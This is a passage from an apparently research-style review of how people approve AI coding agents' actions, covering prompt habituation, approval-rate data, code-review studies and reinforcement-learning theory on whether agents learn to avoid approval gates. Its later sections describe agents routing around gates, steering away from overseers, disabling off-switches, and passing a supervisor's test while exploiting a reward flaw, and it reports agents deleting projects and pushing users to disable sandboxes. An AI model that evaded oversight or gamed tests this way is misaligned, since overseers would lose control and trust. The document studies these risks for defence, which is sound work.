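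The students in Vance and colleagues' three-week app experiment did far better at first. But they had a short list of permissions to refuse, while ordinary Android users had to work out which of 134 permissions mattered. Although the two studies measured different things, the contrast suggests that many people would struggle with permission screens even if they read every one.

Android 6.0, released in 2015, began asking for sensitive permissions while an app was running and let users decide on each one separately. A request to use the camera makes more sense to someone who has just pressed a button to take a photo than to someone reading a list before installation. But the user's first answer usually applied to later uses too, when the app might want the same data for a different purpose. Permission prompts for agents also appear at the moment of use, and answering "don't ask again" creates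 the same problem.

### Browser warnings

People paid much more attention to some browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed between late April and early July 2013. The users had agreed to share their data and were browsing as usual. Malware warnings were for sites that could infect the computer, and phishing warnings were for sites that tried to trick people, for example into giving away passwords. SSL warnings appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, either because someone was intercepting the connection or, often, because the owner had set up the site badly.

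The table shows how often users clicked through each warning to reach the site. The Firefox figure for SSL warnings comes from users of a test version of the browser.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all of the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the share of warnings that people heeded is close to a catch rate. It was between 77% and 93%, compared with 13.6% for the testers in Anthropic's experiment. This is strong evidence that people don't ignore all warnings. But the browser had already done the difficult part by identifying the site as dangerous, and its full-page warning discouraged people from continuing. With an agent's permission prompt, the user has to work out whether the command is dangerous. Leaving a suspicious website is also often easier than stopping an agent in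 the middle of a task.

Even when a warning was correct, people's response depended on what they thought of the site. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warnings varied from week to week, between 11.2% and 24.9%. Akhawe and Felt suggest that this depended on which sites were on the list of dangerous sites. If a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a malicious source, Chrome displayed a warning, but people who trusted the site might not believe it. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that people's browsing history affected whether they heeded Chrome's malware warnings.

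False alarms seem to explain the high click-through rate for SSL warnings better than the number of warnings people saw. Over the roughly five weeks of Chrome data, copies of Chrome that displayed any SSL warnings displayed an average of 3.7, compared with 2.8 for malware warnings, yet people clicked through SSL warnings three times as often. Akhawe and Felt report signs that people paid less attention when warnings were more frequent, but the difference in frequency is unlikely to be the main reason for such a large gap. If most SSL warnings that people have seen came from badly configured sites, they have some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

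### Why Chrome and Firefox differed

It is harder to explain why Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the number of clicks mattered much, although Firefox required three and Chrome only one. Chrome required more clicks than Firefox for malware and phishing warnings, and its users still clicked through those more often. In Firefox, 84% of people who made the first two clicks on an SSL warning also made the third. The warning's appearance probably contributed, since Firefox's version had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.

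Part of the gap may come from which warnings the study counted. Chrome didn't let users bypass SSL warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the study counted only warnings that users could bypass. If users would always have heeded the warnings on those sites, counting those warnings would have narrowed the 37-point gap by up to 15 points.

Another possible cause is that Firefox remembered exceptions by default, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who encounters two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. In Firefox, this person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

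This also applies to the approval rates of coding agents. If a developer tells the agent not to ask again about a test command, dozens of future approvals disappear from the statistics, and the approval rate falls even though the developer is no more careful. Comparing approval rates between products that remember answers differently can therefore be misleading.

People also seemed to read the warnings. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of SSL warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. One possible reason is that an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work normally, so the warning is unexpected.

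Google later tested redesigned SSL warnings in Chrome. New wording did little to improve people's understanding, but a design with visual cues that favoured the safe choice led more people to turn back. Such a design is useful when the safe choice is the same for almost everyone, as with a warning about a dangerous site. It would be much less useful for an agent's ordinary requests, because most of them are harmless and refusing them would stop the work.

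### Differences between agents and earlier software

Coding agents can ask for approval far more often than any of these products did. Even in Vista's first months, half of all sessions had no UAC prompt, whereas some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50 permission prompts in one session. Agents' requests are also mostly harmless, which makes them much more like SSL warnings than malware warnings. Both differences suggest that people reviewing agents' actions will catch fewer of the harmful ones than the catch rates for malware and phishing warnings imply.

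Agents' requests also vary more. A UAC prompt often named a program the user had seen before, and Chrome showed only a few kinds of SSL error. An agent may write a slightly different command each time, so people have more to read and fewer chances to learn which requests are safe. They also can't rely on other users' reviews, as they can in an app store, because perhaps nobody else has seen that exact command in a similar project.

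Developers should understand their agents' requests better than most Android users in 2011 understood permissions, but that doesn't necessarily mean they will review them carefully. In the browser study, Akhawe and Felt treat the use of Linux or of early test versions of a browser as a rough sign of technical skill. Linux users of Firefox clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% of Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. However, Linux users of Chrome were less likely than Windows users to click through malware warnings.

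The largest difference is that an agent chooses its actions anew in each task, while Vista programs changed only when companies decided to rewrite them. Each new version then behaved in much the same way for every customer. Microsoft could track the number of prompting programs over many months and work with the makers of those that caused the most prompts. An agent might use a route that needs no approval in one task and one that does in the next, even if nobody has changed the software.

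An agent that causes fewer prompts may have found a way to do the job with fewer rights, like a rewritten Windows program. For instance, it might read a configuration file that it would once have asked to change. Or it may be making the same change in a way that the rules don't cover. The explanation can differ from one action to the next, so checking the agent's rights once, as one could with a Windows program, isn't enough.

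This also limits how far a developer can safely exempt an agent from prompts. Windows 7 could give administrator rights automatically to a settings panel because Microsoft had written it and knew what it did. Microsoft did not extend this to the Windows command prompt, which can run any script a user or program gives it. An agent that can run shell commands is much more like the command prompt than the settings panel. Its developer can sign the program, but nobody can tell from the signature which command the model will write next.

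## How people approve AI agents' actions in everyday use

Coding agents now generate usage records, but companies mostly publish them as aggregate figures. The best-known figures are for Claude Code. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

### What the approval rates can show

Refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3% in five months, but that doesn't necessarily mean users grew careless. Anthropic doesn't say which users or which weeks either figure covers, and the group of people answering prompts was changing. Auto mode arrived in March, and anyone who adopted it stopped seeing most prompts. Claude Code's user base was also growing quickly, and had doubled between January and mid-February, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

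Suppose half of all prompts go to users who refuse 2% of them, and half to users who refuse 12%. The overall refusal rate is 7%. If the first group grows until it answers 90% of prompts, the rate falls to 3%, even though no user's habits have changed. Better models could also lower the rate by making fewer requests that users want to refuse.

Even a steady 97% would reveal little about how carefully people review. Some refusals stop harmful actions, while others just redirect the agent, so:

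**share of requests refused = h × c + (1 − h) × f**

A 97% approval rate would show that users miss many harmful requests only if such requests were common. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a user who catches 90% of the harmful ones and refuses 2.1% of the rest approves 97% overall. A user who catches only 10% and refuses 2.9% of the rest has the same approval rate. If more than 6% of requests were harmful, users who refuse 3% of all requests would be catching fewer than half of the harmful ones.

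Auto mode's classifier, like OpenAI's automated reviewer, approves nearly all actions but does meaningfully check them. In tests Anthropic published in March, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but 83% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few overeager examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

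Reflexive clicking may well contribute to the gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for individual steps, but it isn't needed to explain the gap. A plan bundles many steps. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and the objections are independent, the user will object to something in 39% of plans that have sixteen steps. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed agent systems and found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, the least informative format in use.

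### Prompts that users switch off or cannot judge

Approval rates also leave out every action that ran without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow a whole scripting language. It isn't clear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who has written a rule has written one that permits almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had also allowed every command that starts with the name of one scripting language.

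62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped approval prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure makes unreviewed work look more common than it is, because it counts someone who once exempted a test command the same as someone who never sees a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, which is a better sign of how much work goes unreviewed.

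*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports, mostly GitHub issues, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated harm. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another case, a sandbox kept blocking legitimate work and the agent kept asking to rerun commands outside it, which led users to disable the sandbox.

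In the 31 reports where a prompt appeared but told the user too little, reading it more closely might not have helped. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes everything in the script. To judge the request, the user would have to read the script and perhaps the other programs it calls.

These two problems account for all 105 reports in which user review played a part. The researchers had no category for a clear prompt that a tired person approved without reading, which is the failure that habituation would produce. Such cases may be rare, but people may also be less willing to post about a disaster they approved themselves, and public complaints seldom mention how long someone looked at a prompt. The reports are therefore good evidence that people switch prompts off and that prompts can be uninformative, but they provide very little evidence about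 habituation.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also tried to compare harm under manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

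At that severity level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap between the two at every severity level it tested.

But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the monitoring flags harmless sessions in each mode. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, including 24 with serious unrequested harm that the monitoring flags. If it also flagged 357 harmless sessions in manual mode and 976 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions it flagged or how many there were in total, so outsiders can't rule this out.

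Auto mode was still optional, so users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database might keep manual approval because the stakes are high, and a mistake there is more likely to reach a severity of 7. Such choices would raise the number of severe mistakes under manual approval. But auto mode sessions probably run longer and include more actions, which would make auto mode look worse in a count per session. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

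The manual sessions are also an imperfect test of human review because allow rules still let some commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that no one saw. If so, part of the gap arose because a smaller share of commands was checked, and the 6.3% may understate how well people reviewed the prompts they did see.

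The comparison shows that serious, unrequested harm occurs in sessions under manual approval. It is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents more of this harm, though the experiment with 1,053 testers, which didn't depend on flagged sessions, also suggests that it does. Neither result describes people who carefully review every action before approving it, and Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them.

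### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

None of the Claude Code figures follow the same person over time. The best data that do are about reviews of finished code. On a public project, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths by experience.

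| Tenth of reviews | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (%) | 27.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Changes requested (%) | 11.2 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict, so even experienced reviewers were far from approving everything. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the second half and 28% less often.

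Over the same tenths, inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, leaving requests in the queue for longer and then inspecting them less. But the waiting time includes the hours before anyone looked at the request, and nobody recorded how long people spent reading.

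The obvious alternatives are that the code got better or that reviewers had good reason to trust it more. The researchers made several checks:

- **General leniency.** In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose.
- **Easier changes.** The typical size of agents' pull requests stayed flat.
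- **One improving agent.** Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, GitHub Copilot and Devin (another coding agent), at 9 to 10 points each.
- **The passage of time.** In separate models for 343 reviewers, approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the calendar date for only 46%.

The first three results are what we would expect if all the agents were improving, and their makers did update them during 2025. The fourth is better evidence against that explanation, because an updated agent should improve for everyone at once. But the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, and reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Developers may also learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. The agent's code would then improve as the team gained experience, and reviewers would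 be right to approve more of it.

The comments don't settle the question either. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more while inspecting as closely as before, and they found that the number of comments fell most among people whose approval rate rose most. But a change with fewer faults attracts fewer comments however closely someone reads it. Yu also led a follow-up on the same reviews, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which tested whether the comments became less informative. Vocabulary variety, information content, references to specific code and requests for specific changes did not decline with experience, and average comment length hardly changed. Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments that were about as substantial as before, which is at least as consistent with better code as with habituation.

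The first study didn't measure code quality over time, as its authors acknowledge. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) provides a partial measure by following merged pull requests from the same dataset for 90 days. Projects later reversed 11.5% of the changes written by people, 12.5% of Copilot's, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. Copilot matters most here because 241 of the 400 reviewers had reviewed its work at least five times, and it is the only agent for which the rise in approval was clearly larger than chance. Its reversal rate was not significantly different from the human rate, so by this measure it would have been reasonable to trust Copilot's code about as much as a colleague's. But Kraishan doesn't report whether the reversal rate changed over the period, and the method misses faulty code that someone rewrote without reversing the original change.

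Kraishan also found that Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. A reviewer's first recorded review is therefore likely to be an opening round of comments, while their last is more likely to be a final sign-off. This could exaggerate the difference between the first and last tenths, though it wouldn't explain the steady rise between them.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects up to November 2025. The share that projects merged stayed fairly stable as each project continued to use agents, and merged agent code introduced bugs about as often as human code, or less often. The stable merge rate fits none of the explanations well, because better code and laxer reviewing should both have raised it. However, nearly two-thirds of these pull requests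 came from Codex, so the results may not apply to the reviewers in the first study, who mostly dealt with Copilot.

The rise in approval is well established, but its cause is unclear. A direct test would compare the number of bugs in changes people approved when they were new to agents with the number in changes they approved later. More bugs in the later changes would mean that reviewers had become less careful, while the same number or fewer would mean that their added trust was probably justified.

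### What developers report about their own care

Reviewing a pull request differs from answering a permission prompt. The reviewer can take hours, other people can see the decision, and the project can usually reverse a bad change. People who review code carefully may still answer permission prompts carelessly, and a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026 suggests that many do. Wu and colleagues asked how often respondents approved seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

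Respondents were most careful about secrets and other sensitive files, though 21% often let agents read them without close review. The figure was highest, at 36%, for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools. Some of this is sensible, because a familiar, low-risk action may not need a close look. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action, which is harder to defend.

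Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. People who let agents do more may come across more incidents, so the difference doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness.

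Salerno and colleagues conducted 18 interviews and surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. When asked how they handled requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." The same person had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar, which sounds like habituation. Another interviewee, with three hours left before a deadline, gave up reading requests almost entirely, seemingly because of workload.

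These answers depend on people noticing and admitting their own carelessness, so the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than a third. The respondents were also volunteers recruited through personal contacts and online communities, and people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to reply. Still, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If they do so in practice, they should catch a larger share of plainly destructive requests than their general habits would suggest.

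The interviews also show why a count of approvals and refusals can miss what the user wanted. Some people intend a refusal to rule out a whole approach, not just one action, but current prompts usually record the same "no" in both cases. Approvals can also cover more than the user intends, and the approval rate would still count them as ordinary approvals. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others.

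### Interrupting instead of approving

Some users who approve actions without looking may instead supervise the agent by interrupting it. In a February 2026 analysis, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

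Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this some support, as 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But users could interrupt more often without paying closer attention. If experienced users' turns contain about 1.8 times as many actions, the same chance of interrupting at each action would raise the rate from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And users who approve actions automatically have to interrupt the agent to object, while those who see prompts can refuse one.

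People mostly interrupt agents for reasons other than danger. Anthropic had a model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

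For most work, watching an agent and interrupting it when needed may be as good as approving each step, or better, because someone who follows the whole task can spot a bad approach that no single approval prompt would reveal. But the user needs time to react, and the action must be reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A user who is watching can stop a clumsy code rewrite halfway through and restore the old code, but an email has usually gone before anyone can interrupt. Automatic approval therefore removes a check on irreversible actions that watching can't replace.

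## When theory predicts that an agent will avoid a gate

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making behaviour that earns more reward more likely. If an agent can finish its training tasks either through an approval gate or around it, a short calculation shows which route earns more reward. Whether the agent learns to take that route depends on the training algorithm, and some well-known algorithms don't respond to refusals at all.

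### A choice between two routes

Suppose the gated route earns a reward of G if the reviewer approves, which happens with probability p. Asking costs c whatever the answer, and a refusal earns nothing. An ungated route earns U. On average the gated route is worth pG − c, so an agent that maximizes reward avoids the gate when:

**U > pG − c**

In this invented example, G is 10 and U is 9, so the ungated route is slightly worse than an approved request.

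| Chance of approval | Cost of asking | Gated route | Ungated route | Better-paid choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 8.7 | 9 | Avoid the gate |
| 97% | 0.2 | 9.5 | 9 | Ask |
| 60% | 0.2 | 5.8 | 9 | Avoid the gate |

If the penalty for asking is 0.2, the agent does better to ask as long as the chance of approval is above 92%. If the penalty is 1, the gated route can't do better than the ungated one, even if the reviewer approves everything.

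Here p is the chance that one particular action is approved, which can differ greatly from the overall approval rate. A careful reviewer approves most harmless requests and refuses most harmful ones, so the agent gains most from avoiding the gate when the action is harmful. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If asking for approval lowers the value of the gated route by 0.2, that route would be worth 8.1 at the early refusal rate and 9.3 at the later one. An approver who misses more harmful requests therefore gives the agent less reason to avoid the gate, although the gate also stops less harm. Conversely, a company that replaces tired reviewers with a strict classifier, and then trains its agent against that classifier, should watch for a fall in coverage.

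The result also depends on what the agent can do after a refusal. If it can still take the ungated route, asking is worth pG + (1 − p)U − c. With a 60% chance of approval and c = 0.2, that comes to 9.4, so the agent does best to ask first and take the ungated route if the reviewer refuses. This rerouting would appear in the agent's records, but a researcher who looked only for agents that never ask would miss it.

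### When the agent shares the user's goals

In the cases so far, a refusal has only made the agent worse off. But an agent that shares the user's goals would welcome a refusal that prevents harm, and this can reverse the effect of an approver who can't reliably tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a damaged bracket that the operator can't see. Taking the item quickly is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, while stopping is worth 0. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so she expects the action to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. The robot expects her to approve despite the damage, so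 asking would only lose it 100. It takes the item without asking, and the stack probably falls.

In Tong's model, the remedy is for the operator to treat the request itself as a warning. If the robot asks only when it has detected a problem, she should stop it whenever it asks. This would be hard with today's coding agents, because they ask about so many harmless actions that the user can learn very little from a request.

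An agent that asks less can also be doing what the user would want. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses whether to act or ask, and a human who chooses whether to trust it or step in. They prove that, under certain conditions, the human is no worse off when the agent gains by acting alone. In the simplest case, both have the same reward, so anything that helps one helps the other.

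The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent's and the human's rewards differ. If each side's reward can deviate from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for a safety violation in one of Overman and Bayati's experiments. The actual loss may be far below the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

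### Adding an overseer to the model

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, to find out whether an agent would learn to avoid intervention. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state.

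Langlois and Everitt's "modified-action" version adds a rule that determines which action actually takes place:

**P(action a takes place | policy π, state s)**

Without an overseer, the probability that action a is carried out is the probability that the policy chooses it. With an approval gate, the policy might choose to delete a folder, and a rule might replace the deletion with doing nothing. The rule can also depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who tests how the agent would behave in another situation before letting it proceed.

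An agent in this model can avoid intervention in two ways. It can steer toward states where the overseer intervenes less, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call a motive to do this an adversarial state incentive. Or it can stay in its current state and choose an action that doesn't trigger the intervention. They call a motive to do this an adversarial policy incentive. A coding agent would be doing the first if it moved a job to a machine with fewer rules, and the second if it used an ungated tool for the current step. Steering may be harder to spot in a log, because it can happen many steps before any harm and each step may look innocent.

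### How three algorithms learn from an intervention

**Direct reward maximization** tries out different policies, adds up the reward each one earns, and moves toward those that earn the most. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly make random changes to a policy and favour the better results, work this way. Interventions that lower a policy's total reward count against it, so the algorithm favours policies that avoid them, whether by steering or by choosing actions that don't trigger them.

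**Q-learning** keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate toward:

**r + γ × (the highest Q value available in the next state)**

Here r is the reward just received. In Langlois and Everitt's version, the algorithm updates the estimate for the action that took place, which may not be the one the agent chose. If the agent chooses to delete a folder and the overseer makes it wait, any loss of reward lowers the estimate for waiting, and the estimate for deleting doesn't change. The formula also assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action in the next state. It doesn't include the overseer's rule, so Q-learning gives the agent no incentive to avoid intervention.

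Langlois and Everitt prove that the estimates converge to the values that would be correct without an overseer, provided that every action takes place in every state infinitely often. A gate that always blocks an action would break this condition, and the agent would never find out what the action earns.

**Sarsa** resembles Q-learning, but it uses the value of the next action instead of the highest Q value in the next state. With an overseer, "the next action" could mean the action the policy chooses or the one that takes place. Langlois and Everitt call the version that uses the policy's choice Virtual Sarsa, and it ignores intervention just as Q-learning does. Their Empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes place, so its estimates include the effect of future interventions. It can learn to avoid states where the overseer will overrule it. Once in a state, though, it chooses an action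 as if the overseer couldn't change it, so it has no incentive to prefer actions that won't trigger an intervention. In some environments it never settles on a policy.

### A supervisor who tests the agent first

Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms on a task with three states. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In either place it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. When the agent is in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces it to abort, for a reward of −3.

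The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chosen place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
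| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always worked properly would average a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa started with that policy because of how the program broke ties, and then learned policies that got less reward. Only the evolution strategy found the highest-reward policy, which was to behave well in the supervisor's test but exploit the flaw in reality. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms.

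Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable even though they earn the least, because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious. At an approval gate, an agent like this would keep requesting the harmful action. Coverage would stay high, but safety would depend entirely on the reviewer, whose attention may well decline as the requests repeat.

### The off-switch task

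Langlois and Everitt also used a task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments. The agent walks across a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. On the way it has to cross a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends at step 100. It can prevent this by first stepping on a button, but this makes the route longer.

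According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route earns 42 points if nothing interrupts the agent, and the route by the button earns 38. An interrupted agent scores −100, so the direct route averages −29. Pressing the button would still give a higher average score if the chance of interruption were only 3%, the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse, because an interruption lowers the score by 142 points and pressing the button lowers it by four. A coding agent that can easily recover from a refusal has much less to gain from avoiding one.

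In a slightly altered version of the task, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned not to press the button, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press it. Some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think this was probably due to unstable training.

Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In another task, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky because they ignored this randomness, as they ignored any other change to their actions. The two algorithms that had pressed the button avoided the whisky.

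Researchers already knew that Q-learning could ignore interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do more valuable work outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions as part of the task, it has more reason to stay inside, even though its owners would rather it went out.

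Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't, though a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Their proof requires interruptions to be uncertain at first and become certain only gradually, so that the agent can still explore. They left open whether algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without first estimating the value of each action, could also be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly train language-model agents with such algorithms.

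### What counts as the action for a language model

These algorithms are called policy gradient methods. The model attempts a task several times, and a scoring system gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes the text from the better attempts more likely and the text from the worse ones less likely.

Leike and colleagues write that policy gradient methods are not safely interruptible by default, but that a simple change can sometimes make them so. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, on a single task with three options. Under an unusual rule, the less the policy favoured an option, the more likely that option was to take place. The evolution strategy learned to exploit this and averaged 0.55 points, but REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning. The test is weak evidence about approval gates, though, because the rule depended on the policy's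 probabilities for all three options, whereas a reviewer responds to the one action the agent proposes.

Which action the training system records matters more. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a training system for agents, treats everything the model writes in one call as a single action. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines an action as the text the model generates, and leaves text from the environment out of the training calculation. With an approval gate, either system would record the model's request as the action before the reviewer saw it. Any refusal would then reach the model as part of its next input.

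Langlois and Everitt point out that even Q-learning, which can otherwise ignore an overseer, learns to take interventions into account if the system records the action before anyone changes it. The intervention then becomes part of how the environment responds. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safety filters, describes earlier work that records actions in this way.

A language model trained with a gate in place would therefore probably be under much the same pressure as a direct reward maximizer. If refused requests lead to lower scores, training will make similar requests less likely. The model could respond by proposing safer actions, avoiding the reviewer or using tools that don't trigger the gate. The theory alone isn't enough to predict which of these it would learn, because that depends on how each one is scored.

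Developers could try to record the action that takes place instead of the one the agent proposed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a "shield" that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, after which the learner can update its estimate for either the original action or the replacement. In both cases, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) explains that an agent trained this way with policy gradients learns from behaviour that differs from its own policy, and may not converge to the best policy. Recording the replacement is even more awkward when a language model's action is refused, because the replacement is "do nothing", which the model did not write.

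A simpler option would be to leave refused attempts out of training. In the example where 60% of requests are approved and asking subtracts 0.2 from the reward, every remaining gated attempt would earn 9.8, more than the 9 from the ungated route, so refusals would no longer push the model away from the gate. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted attempts is likely to introduce its own bias. The model would probably never learn from a refusal that a request was unacceptable.

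### Whether asking costs the agent anything

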